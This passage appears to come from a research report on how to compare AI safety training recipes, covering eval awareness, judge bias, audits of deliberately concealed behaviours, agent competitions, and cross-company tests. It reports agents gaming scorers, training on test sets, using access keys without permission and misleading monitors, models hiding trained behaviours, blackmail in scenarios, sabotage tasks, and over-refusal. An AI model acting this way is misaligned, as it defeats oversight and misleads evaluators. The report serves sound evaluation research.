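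Developers can also find a pattern in the model's internal activity that is associated with tests and suppress it while the model responds. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing some of these patterns, such as one for fake or suspicious content, made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), were milder. Suppression modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects elsewhere.

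Anthropic offers two explanations for the Opus result. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests, or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse. In the second case, it would suspect a test just as often when a real criminal asked for help. In the invented example, if recipe B's model also suspected a test in 60% of real cases, its real rate of misbehaviour would be 7.6%, and the audit would have ranked the recipes correctly.

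There is some evidence that models' suspicion of being tested carries over to real requests. When Kissane and colleagues used harmful requests from real chats, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 both mentioned a test, but only in about 1% of responses. That is too rare to explain much of the models' caution in real use, unless they suspect tests far more often than they mention them.

Making tests more realistic is a gentler intervention and has changed behaviour less. Petri 2.0's remedies left the rate of misaligned behaviour about the same for most models. In the coding audits by Kissane and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often after the realism win rate rose sevenfold. But the judge could still identify most of those audits, so a model that drops its caution only when nearly certain it is in real use would not have shown a change. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic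 reports that the model voices awareness of being tested significantly more than earlier models did, but with "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

A single measure of awareness may also hide opposing effects. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates reasoning that the user is testing the model's abilities from reasoning that the user is testing its boundaries. On one set of prompts, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning suggested a test of ability. A recipe that shifted the model's reasoning from one kind to the other could change its safety score a lot without changing how often it mentions tests.

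### Why spoken awareness is an incomplete measure

A falling rate of spoken awareness can mean that a model recognises fewer tests or that it has stopped mentioning them. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite AISI's figures for two versions of Claude Opus:

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a test without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |
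| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

The newer model seems much less aware of tests when judged by its spontaneous remarks, but it identifies far more of them when asked directly. However, asking afterwards may itself prompt the suspicion. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently classified real coding sessions as tests when asked to rate how realistic a transcript was.

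Measures of models' spoken awareness of being tested can also disagree. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) that Anthropic's own measure showed more of it in Opus 4.8 than in recent models, while the Petri results showed less.

Researchers have therefore looked for awareness inside models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a direction in the internal activity of each of six open models that partly separated test prompts from real chats. But on individual prompts, this signal barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19 for every model and was mostly no stronger than for a random direction. The signal became clearer after SFT, so recipes may affect unstated awareness as well as stated awareness. However, the test prompts and real chats also differed in topic and length, which may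 explain some of the signal.

In their results for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, stated awareness of being tested did not fall again after DPO. On prompts from an honesty test, 3.4% of responses showed at least weak signs of awareness after SFT, compared with 3.8% after DPO and 6.1% in the final reasoning model. The effect of a training stage evidently depends on the prompts.

Checking such internal measures is difficult because nobody knows which prompts a model has recognised as tests. Donnelly and colleagues tried to solve this by training Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, while keeping any mention of tests out of its reasoning. None of the three families of methods they tried for reading the model's internal activity reliably predicted the symbol. The symbol is also an imperfect guide to alignment tests. It appeared on 99.7% of questions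 from MMLU, a knowledge exam, but on only 5% of HarmBench requests and almost never in agent scenarios, where unspoken awareness would matter most for an audit.

### Errors by the judge

A judge's rating can go wrong in several ways. Suppose judge *j* gives model *i* the rating

$$r_{ij} = q_i + a_j + b_{ij} + e$$

where *q* is how badly the model behaved, *a* is the judge's general severity, *b* is its bias for or against that model, and *e* is random error. If one judge scores both recipes, *a* cancels out of the difference, and averaging over many transcripts shrinks *e*. Neither removes *b*.

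Anthropic measured these errors for the first version of Petri by having five models judge the same transcripts. When a judge rated the same transcripts twice, its two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. o4-mini was lenient towards every model and gave mostly 1s and 10s. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did, but largely agreed with those judges about other companies' models. Anthropic describes the evidence that judges favour models from their own developer as slight.

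Family bias could also affect a comparison of two recipes applied to the same base model. GPT-4o wrote some of Tülu 3's safety responses and rated its preference pairs, so a GPT judge might score a model trained on that data higher than one trained on Claude's responses.

Length and style can bias a judge in the same way. If one recipe teaches a model to explain its refusals at length and another teaches it to refuse in a sentence, a judge that gives thorough answers higher scores will favour the first model even if both refuse the same requests. Researchers can check for this by shortening or rewriting some responses without changing what they disclose, then having the judge score both versions.

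Blind scoring removes the most obvious source of bias. The researcher deletes model and developer names, then shuffles the transcripts from both recipes together. A judge may still recognise its own family's style, so it also makes sense to use judges from several model families and report each judge's ranking as well as the average.

Averaging scores across judges from different families can also bias the comparison. In Petri 2.0, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each had one model among the three judges, while xAI, which makes Grok, had none. If every judge scored its own family's models 0.03 points too favourably, the first three companies' models would gain 0.01 points on average and Grok would gain nothing. Dropping each company's own judge would remove that advantage, but different sets of judges would then score different companies' models, so differences in the judges' severity would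 no longer cancel out.

Several judges can also share an error, and only human labels can reveal it. For example, a judge that confuses refusal with safety may pass a response that opens with a refusal and then gives the dangerous details, or flag a real refusal because it discusses the harmful subject. In the study by Chang and colleagues, WildGuard wrongly flagged many real refusals, and correcting these errors with human labels nearly halved the average rate of non-refusal.

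If a share *p* of a model's responses is harmful, and the judge catches a share *S* of those and correctly clears a share *C* of the others, the measured rate is

$$m = pS + (1-p)(1-C)$$

so the researcher can recover the true rate from

$$p = \frac{m + C - 1}{S + C - 1}$$

Suppose recipe A's model gives harmful responses 5% of the time and recipe B's 15%, and the judge flags 80% of harmful responses and 10% of harmless ones. The measured rates are then 13.5% for A and 20.5% for B, which preserves the order but shrinks the gap from 10 points to 7. If A's model explains its refusals in more detail, and the judge flags 20% of its harmless responses, A's measured rate rises to 23%, and B scores better despite its higher true rate.

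People should therefore label a random sample of responses from each recipe, without knowing which recipe produced them. A correction based on one model's responses may not suit another's. The sample also has to be fairly large, because with 200 harmless responses, an estimate of 90% for *C* has a margin of error of about 4 points.

### Planting flaws to test the audit

When two recipes get the same audit score, the models may be equally safe, or the audit may have missed a difference. Researchers can measure how much an audit misses by running it on models with known flaws. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models, some with subtle flaws and others with obvious ones.

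Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. The team started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations and through synthetic documents. It then used two methods to train the models not to admit the behaviour when asked, which gave 56 models (14 × 2 × 2). Before this concealment training, the models trained on documents admitted the behaviour on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on conversations on about 9%. The more effective concealment method reduced both rates to 2% or less.

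An investigating agent then examined each model and had up to ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, it identified the behaviour about 37% of the time. The best tools, which used another model to generate varied prompts, raised this above 50%. The agent found flattery easily because it showed up in nearly every response. One model praised only Anthropic employees, and the agent usually missed this until a tool produced messages written as if by them.

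With a detection rate of 37%, an audit that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden flaw. If half of all models had a hidden flaw and the agent never raised a false alarm, 39% of the models it cleared would still be flawed. Petri's own detection rate could be higher or lower, because Petri rates behaviour and doesn't have to name a hidden cause. The agent could use Petri as one of its tools, but most of Petri's seeds concern sabotage and so match these behaviours poorly.

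Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on documents were substantially easier to audit than models with the same hidden behaviour trained on conversations. This is a serious problem for comparing recipes, because a recipe whose flaws are harder to find will look safer.

An audit needs to be tested as a whole, because tools that worked in isolation did not always work for the agent. Some tools produced clear evidence of the hidden behaviour, but the agent used them too rarely, followed false leads or failed to draw the right conclusion.

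Researchers comparing recipes can run a small test of an audit's sensitivity by training a copy of their model to misbehave more often, by about the difference they hope to detect, and auditing it alongside the original. If the audit can't distinguish the two, a tie between recipes is very weak evidence that their models misbehave equally often.

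## Competitions with a common model, budget and hidden test

A researcher who compares other people's recipes has to choose the training settings, and a losing developer can object that those settings didn't suit its data. A competition leaves that choice to the contestants. The organiser fixes the starting model, the computing budget and the rules, and each contestant submits the best recipe or trained model it can. A separate evaluator then scores every entry, partly on tests that no contestant has seen.

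*NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition* (2025) describes an early contest of this kind between human teams, each limited to a single GPU. The organisers ranked entries by a weighted sum of their scores on an open set of tasks and a closed set, which was published only after submissions ended. A model scored zero on any task it was too slow to finish, so the contest rewarded speed as well as good training.

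*PostTrainBench* (2026) gives each competing AI agent ten hours on one GPU to improve a small base model's score on a benchmark such as a maths exam. Some agents trained on the test set, downloaded models that had already been fine-tuned, or generated data with access keys they found and had no permission to use. According to *BAITBENCH* (2026), which measures such shortcuts, the agents' files included a program that scored their model on the test set. Keeping the test set on a separate evaluator makes training on it much harder.

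### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applies this design to alignment. The contestants were agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Five of them worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, sharing their results and code, so the competition was between methods more than between agents. An attempt went as follows:

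1. The agent read a survey of earlier research and the current leaderboard, then chose an idea.
2. It wrote a short paper describing the method. The system froze the text before training, so the agent could not change its explanation to fit the result.
3. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, checked the code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or training data from the agent itself, another leading model or any larger model.
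4. The agent's program trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate evaluator scored the trained model on three to five visible benchmarks. The agents knew the names of these benchmarks and the model's starting scores, but never saw the questions.

The score was the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed on each benchmark, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved got zero. Methods also had to pass a capability check. The table shows how much of the gap the best method closed on the visible benchmarks, and the larger model on which the team later tried a leading method.

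| Failure | What the model does wrong | Target model | Larger model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | Qwen3.5 2B | Qwen3.5 4B | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows is false when pressured | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in what it reads | Qwen3.5 2B | Qwen3.5 4B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | Phi-4-mini 3.8B | Olmo 3 7B | 67% |
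| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo 3 7B | Phi-4 14B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | Phi-4-mini 3.8B | Phi-4 14B | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-4 14B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | 40% |
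| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo 3 7B | Phi-4 14B | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Abandons the truth to agree with the user | Qwen3.5 2B | Qwen3.5 4B | 26% |

These percentages don't show which failures are easiest to fix, because the models and benchmarks differ. The team also chose models with plenty of room to improve. All the target models were already assistants, so the methods supplemented their developers' recipes.

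For every failure, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the original model on a hidden benchmark. The improvements carried over when the team applied its selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, four of them from a different family. But these tests compared each method only with the same model without extra training, so they don't show whether a winner would still beat its closest rivals on the larger model.

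The capability check was lenient. It used only 300 questions from MMLU and 200 each from GSM8K and IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, so a method failed only if it lost more than about 11 to 13 points on one of them. IFEval scores fell for all ten reported methods, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, and the reward-hacking method also lost 10 points on GSM8K. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in capability but does not show that capability is unchanged.

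### Optimising a single benchmark

The team tested whether several visible benchmarks were necessary by running a prompt-injection search that scored methods on only one. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks from the main search, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

The same method closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, the hidden benchmark for prompt injection. InjecAgent alone would not have revealed the problem, which is a good reason to use several hidden benchmarks.

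A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave a similar result. Three teams, each with eight agents, optimised different benchmarks. The typical agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap on its team's benchmark, but the winners' average change on three other refusal benchmarks was at most 0.03 in either direction, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Optimising for one benchmark also rewarded needless refusal. On HarmBench, the methods that exceeded a limit on over-refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that stayed within it.

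### How a hidden test becomes a validation set

The hidden benchmark was a fair test of the leaderboard's top method, because the leaderboard used only the visible benchmarks. But the team then used the hidden scores to choose among the three leading methods for each failure, and took the highest scorer forward to the Petri audit and the larger models. This made the hidden benchmark a validation set, so the chosen method's score on it was probably a little too high.

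As with picking the best of several training runs, the bias grows with the number of candidates. If every method has a true pass rate of 70% and the hidden benchmark has 200 questions, the top score will on average be 2.7 points too high with three methods and more than 8 points too high with 150.

Petri served as the final test because nobody had used its results to choose a method. In audits of one, three and five turns, the selected methods did better than the untrained models on almost every combination of failure and audit length.

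For two failures, the team also audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard. The scores below run from 1 (safest) to 10.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The leaderboard identified poor methods but did not separate the best from the merely decent. The winning deception method was no safer in the audit than a mid-ranked one. Four methods per failure are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is a concern for anyone comparing two good recipes, because both would probably rank in the top half.

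In another experiment, the agents optimised the Petri scores directly. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The training method was fixed, so only the data recipe varied. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best recipe had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model.

The winning recipe had only about 2,400 examples, and Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. That comparison covers only the ten failures in the audit, while production training has many other aims. The agent had also been optimising for the audit, so the audit was no longer an independent test.

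### Comparing the agents with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and followed the same rules. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The team implemented each idea and ran the training with three seeds. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures.

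The contest was uneven because the researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and picking the best favours lucky runs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the humans closed 20%. The agents' figure averages the best method from each of several searches, but the human figure averages all six human ideas. The difference is much smaller when the best methods are compared, with Claude's performing 20% better than the best human one.

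The scoring rules were also harder on people who had only one attempt. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. An idea that greatly improved three benchmarks but slightly worsened a fourth would score zero, and its author had no chance to discover the problem and fix it.

On the other four failures, the best of the researchers' untested ideas beat everything the five agents found in the first 2.8 to 14.5 hours. The agents pulled ahead by trying many more ideas. Thirty agent searches that started from a human idea reached about the same scores as 30 that did not.

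Agents can make repeated attempts cheaply. At the study's estimate of $4 per agent-hour, running five agents for 48 hours costs $960, excluding GPUs, while eight hours of one researcher's time costs $1,200. A fairer test of research ability would give agents and researchers the same number of scored attempts, then retrain each side's winner with new seeds and test it on a fresh benchmark.

### How the rules affect who wins

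Without the ban on data from stronger models, an agent could train the target model on Claude's responses, and the score would partly reflect how well Claude behaves. But the ban would also disqualify many real recipes, including Tülu 3, which used GPT-4o to write some of its safety responses, and Olmo 3, whose SFT responses came from DeepSeek-R1. Under these rules, 74% of the agents' methods used text that the target model had generated.

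The short budget favours small datasets and simple training. The median number of examples ranged from about 300 for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination, and only two of 1,601 methods relied mainly on reinforcement learning. The SFT stage of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 took about 190 GPU-hours, or 380 times the limit. For most failures, methods with more data did not score higher, but the budget ruled out datasets that need days of training.

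Limits on the training method matter too. The team repeated the sycophancy search under several restrictions:

| What the agents could use | Best result |
|---|---|
| SFT on unmodified public data | 6.0% |
| SFT on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| SFT plus matching the probabilities of a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method and data | 26.4% |

Each row comes from one search, so the difference between the first two means little. But in a contest limited to SFT, every data recipe for sycophancy would have scored in the bottom few points of the scale, where real differences between them are hard to detect.

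Twelve agents spent a week searching for ways to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in GLM-4-32B, a much larger model. The highest-scoring method reached 48.0 out of 100, but the team rejected it because the trained model refused too many harmless requests. The best method within the refusal limit scored 21.6, and a slightly stricter limit would have disqualified it too.

### A contest for developers' own recipes

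An organiser could use a similar design to compare the recipes that developers actually use:

1. Each developer submits a program that prepares the training data and trains the model, along with any fixed data it needs. The program can generate new responses from whichever base model it receives, which a fixed dataset cannot do.
2. Developers may use data from stronger models but must declare it. The organiser ranks entries with and without such data separately.
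3. One division fixes the training method and compares data recipes. Another lets developers choose their own method and compares full recipes within a compute limit.
4. The organiser announces some base models in advance and draws others at random after submissions close. Every recipe gets the same number of tuning attempts on each base model.
5. The organiser trains each entry with several seeds and ranks it by its average, not its best run.
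6. People who have not seen the entries write a sealed test with several unfamiliar families of scenarios, harmless requests and capability questions. The organiser fixes the ranking rule, runs the test once and never uses it again for a later contest.

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) describes AlgoPerf, a contest between algorithms for training neural networks, and offers a precedent for limiting tuning and drawing tasks at random. The contest's organisers randomly sampled held-out variants of the known tasks. They also cut tuning attempts from 20 to 5, which saved computing and reduced the risk of overfitting to the known tasks.

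The full design would require a lot of compute. Four recipes on four base models with four seeds require 64 training runs, and five tuning attempts for each pairing of recipe and base model add another 80. If each run took as long as SFT and DPO for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, the total would be about 39,000 GPU-hours.

Even then, the contest could only separate recipes that differ by several points. If the gap between two recipes varies across base models with a standard deviation of 4 points, and runs of each recipe vary by 3, the standard error of the average gap is

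$$\sqrt{\frac{4^2}{4} + \frac{2 \times 3^2}{4 \times 4}} \approx 2.3 \text{ points}$$

Most of this comes from having only four base models.

### How contestants game the scoring

An earlier Anthropic study shows why contestants should get few chances to query the final test. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A score of 0 meant no improvement over the weak model, and 1 meant matching a strong model trained on the correct labels. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, whereas two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods.

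The agents could submit predictions to a remote scorer as often as they liked, and some of them exploited it:

- They trained with many seeds, kept the model with the best test score and used it to train the next generation.
- They changed the prediction for one test question and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer.
- In maths, they found that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. In coding, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which of those models tended to be right.
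- They ran the code they were supposed to judge, so they no longer needed the weak model's labels.

Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of this, and they acknowledge that unlimited submissions in effect turned their test set into a validation set. Capping submissions stopped the gaming only when the limit was very low, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. When the team tried one of the best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training systems, it added only 0.5 points, which was within the margin of error.

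The August 2026 study made it harder to extract answers, because its agents submitted trained models instead of predictions. Monitors still flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as attempts to cheat. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Ten methods copied a benchmark's format in their training data, and in eight cases the agent tried to mislead the monitor. Some attempts fell into more than one of these groups. Only one flagged method reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

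Ranking each method by the average of all its runs would remove the reward for resubmitting it. Concealment is harder to prevent, and 2.4% is only the share that the monitors caught. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the same monitors might catch a smaller share of cheating by agents that were.

### Errors that tests share

A competition can also go wrong when nobody cheats. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AISI, argues that automated research could make a dangerous model look safe even if the agents don't intend to deceive anyone.

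Their argument starts from tasks that people judge badly in systematic ways. People can easily check whether a program runs, but they have to use judgement to decide how much an honesty test reveals about a future model's conduct. If developers train agents to win human approval, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones that reviewers miss. Later experiments expose such mistakes in many sciences, but in alignment a developer might release a dangerous model before anyone notices the mistake.

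Bowkis and colleagues also warn about combining evidence whose errors are related. Ten papers that all find a model safe can all be wrong if they share one false assumption, even though their agreement looks convincing. AI agents make this more likely because copies of one model have the same training and blind spots.

The competition design deals with part of this problem. A persuasive paper cannot raise an agent's score, so the scores are good evidence of whether a method improved a particular benchmark. People still have to judge whether the benchmark measures the right thing. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 questions and 25 responses before accepting each benchmark, which would catch obvious faults but could easily miss rare or subtle ones.

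Errors that the tests share are a greater concern. In the August 2026 study, Claude models proposed the methods, checked the code, ran the audits and judged the transcripts. Suppose each of four tests has a 20% chance of missing a flaw. If their errors are independent, all four will miss it 0.16% of the time. But if they use the same judge, and there is a 5% chance that this judge cannot recognise the flaw, all four will miss it at least 5% of the time, which is about 30 times as often.

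Adding more tests with the same judge cannot bring the risk below 5%, which is another reason to use judges from several companies, human labels and tests written by separate teams.

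## Comparing closed models from different companies

Comparing developers' own recipes directly would require data that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret. Without it, outsiders can only test the finished systems, and they cannot tell how much of a better score comes from pretraining, data, method or any filter that the company runs around the model. This limit applies to the specification stress test, the Petri 2.0 comparisons and the exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models.

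### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company used the other's developer API, and both relaxed some of the safety filters outside the models. The results therefore describe the models without the extra instructions and filters of a product such as ChatGPT, which mostly rules out product safeguards as an explanation for the differences between them. Those differences could still come from pretraining, data or training method.

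*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half of the exercise. The main test was an automated audit much like Petri's. The auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual training to refuse, worked from 250 seed instructions. The ordinary Claude Opus 4 judged the transcripts and did not see which model had produced them, unless the model named itself. The scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

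- GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated most readily with misuse. They gave detailed help with drug synthesis, bombs and planning attacks, often after a simple direct request. Claude Opus 4 resisted more, while Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 were the most cautious.
- o3 also refused the most harmless requests, with high over-refusal scores in about 4% of transcripts, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.
- Every model sometimes encouraged users who seemed to have delusions, most often Opus 4 and GPT-4.1.
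- Every model occasionally reported wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked, and Opus 4 did so slightly more than the rest.

Bowman and colleagues decline to make precise quantitative comparisons between the two companies' models. They knew their own models better, had more access to them, and could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. They also ran the audit in software that was built for Claude and presents tools as plain text. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with the tools in about 6% of transcripts. The team doubts that this changed the findings on misuse and sycophancy, but it complicated the tests of deception and self-preservation, for which they published no audit scores.

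In a separate set of hand-built scenarios, o3 blackmailed someone in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%, but the team had to modify the scenarios for these two models, so their rates are also not comparable with those of the other four.

A second auditor, running on Claude Sonnet 4, investigated each model 50 times, choosing its own lines of attack and mostly trying short requests. It scored o3 no better than the Claude models on harmful output. The results of two audits by the same team therefore conflict on whether o3 was ahead at all, which makes it hard to attribute its lead to better training.

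### OpenAI's tests of Claude

OpenAI (2025) covered jailbreaks, hallucination (stating false things as fact), scheming and the instruction hierarchy, the rule that a model should put the standing instructions in its system prompt ahead of a user's requests. The right-hand column of the table gives a reason to be careful with each result.

| Test | Best results | What complicates the comparison |
|---|---|---|
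| Keeping a password secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3, all perfect | Too easy to separate the best models |
| Obeying the system prompt when a user pushes against it | Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, slightly ahead of o3 | People had found the prompts by attacking particular models, mainly OpenAI's |
| Resisting jailbreaks | o3 and o4-mini | The automatic judge made more errors on Claude's responses |
| Acting as a maths tutor who must not give away answers | o3, o4-mini, and Sonnet 4 with reasoning off | The test left out a channel for instructions that only OpenAI's models have |
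| Scheming in 13 agent scenarios | o3 and Sonnet 4 | Almost all the scenarios had been designed to catch OpenAI's smaller reasoning models |

The jailbreak test disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. The score reflects only the 10% of attempts that produced the most harmful responses, so it measures a model's worst failures. The two Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's researchers read the responses and concluded that most of this gap came from the judge marking tactful refusals as failures. Claude's style of refusing, a product of fine-tuning, had therefore lowered its safety score. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly weaker even after allowing for such errors.

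The tutor test shows how hard it is to treat two companies' models equally. OpenAI's models accept a "developer message" as well as a system prompt. Claude has no equivalent, so OpenAI compared the models using the system prompt alone. With the developer message, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. The comparison therefore understates how well OpenAI's models behave when a customer sets them up as intended.

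In the scheming test, OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times and found almost no difference between the two companies' models. Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than off. OpenAI left Claude's reasoning on in most of its tests, while Anthropic's main audit ran Claude with it off, so the two reports often describe the same models in different modes.

### Refusing to answer or risking an error

The companies' models differed most in how they handled factual questions without web access. On a test about real people, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 made very few errors but refused far more often, and refusal rates in the hallucination tests reached 70%. o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct responses but also made more errors. GPT-4o, which does not use extended reasoning, performed best overall. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o3 and the two Claude models had about the same ratio of right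 to wrong answers, but the Claude models answered fewer questions.

Which behaviour is better depends on how much an error costs. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and an error costs *k* points. If a model refuses a share *r* of questions and gets a share *a* of the others right, its average score is

$$(1-r)\,\big[a - k(1-a)\big]$$

Suppose two models each get half of the questions they answer right (*a* = 0.5). Out of 100 questions, one model refuses 70 and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while the other refuses 10 and gets 45 right and 45 wrong. A right answer earns one point, a refusal earns zero, and an error loses *k* points. At *k* = 0.5, the model that refuses less scores higher, by 22.5 to 7.5. At *k* = 2, the model that refuses more scores higher, by −15 to −45. The ranking changes at *k* = 1, which is the ratio of right to wrong answers for both models.

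A model that refuses mainly when it is unsure should be right more often when it does answer. Claude refused many questions, but it was right only about as often as o3 when it answered. Either its refusals did not single out the questions it would have got wrong, which would be a weakness of fine-tuning, or it knew fewer of the answers to begin with, which would mostly be a weakness of pretraining. The published scores are not enough to tell which. OpenAI also chose the SimpleQA questions to be hard for ChatGPT, which puts its own models at a disadvantage.

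### Joint tests since 2025

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* revealed that the two companies had come close to a second exchange. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* reported that the proposed deal would be legally binding and would give each company access to the other's commercial models, provided it kept none of the data. Mint described the talks as continuing, but *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the deal fell through at the contract stage. A second exchange on these terms would have had the same limits as the first, because neither company would have seen the other's base model or data.

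METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the private reasoning that Anthropic's team had lacked in 2025. They also shared unpublished information about how they use and monitor AI. But METR designed the exercise to assess whether agents working inside these companies could cause harm, not to determine which company fine-tunes better.

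### What outsiders can work out for themselves

Outsiders can try to isolate the effect of fine-tuning by comparing successive versions of one company's model. Features the versions share cancel out, so the change in score reflects what the company changed. After the 2025 exercise, for example, Bowman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 was significantly better than Opus 4 on misuse and moderately better on sycophancy. To attribute these improvements to fine-tuning, a reader has to assume that both versions came from the same base model and that nothing else relevant changed.

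OpenAI's models show how this assumption can fail. The company attributed GPT-5's improvement on misuse partly to its new safety training, but much else had changed since o3. Even a valid before-and-after comparison ranks only one company's recipes against each other. If company A cuts harmful responses from 20% to 10% and company B cuts them from 4% to 2%, A's improvement is larger in percentage points and equal in proportion, but neither measure shows how well either recipe would work on the other company's model.

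With open models, a researcher can rank two developers by subtracting each base model's score from its fine-tuned version's score and comparing the gains. This assumes that a recipe would produce the same gain on any base model. That assumption failed in the email-agent experiment by Li, Wichers and colleagues, where the same fine-tuning reduced harmful behaviour by twice as many points in one Qwen assistant as in another. If two companies had released those models, an outsider using this method would have concluded that one company's recipe was twice as good as the other's.

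The test must also measure the same thing in the base and fine-tuned versions. A base model may ramble instead of answering a dangerous question, and a judge could score that as safe. This design also can't be applied to most of the leading commercial models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google and xAI as having released weights only for models less capable than their frontier ones.

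Researchers can also run one test on many models and adjust for capability, for instance by fitting

$$\text{safety}_i = \alpha + \beta \cdot \text{capability}_i + \delta_{\text{developer}} + \varepsilon_i$$

where *i* is a model, β is the effect of capability, δ is what remains for each developer and ε is random error. A researcher who reads δ as the quality of a developer's fine-tuning assumes that the capability score measures the abilities that matter for this test, and that they matter equally for every company's models. In OpenAI's jailbreak test, Claude resisted some requests translated into languages such as Guarani, apparently because it did not understand them. A capability score based on English exams would not correct for that, and the equation would credit Anthropic with better safety training. Even a perfect adjustment would leave δ containing everything else that the developer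 does differently, including how it filters its pretraining corpus.

Bowman and colleagues used a simpler adjustment for SHADE-Arena, in which a model does an ordinary task while secretly trying to complete a harmful one. They divided each model's success rate on the harmful task by its success rate on the ordinary one. The Claude models were much better at sabotage in absolute terms, but most of their lead came from being better at the tasks in general. Given their general ability, o3 was worse at sabotage than expected and o4-mini was better.

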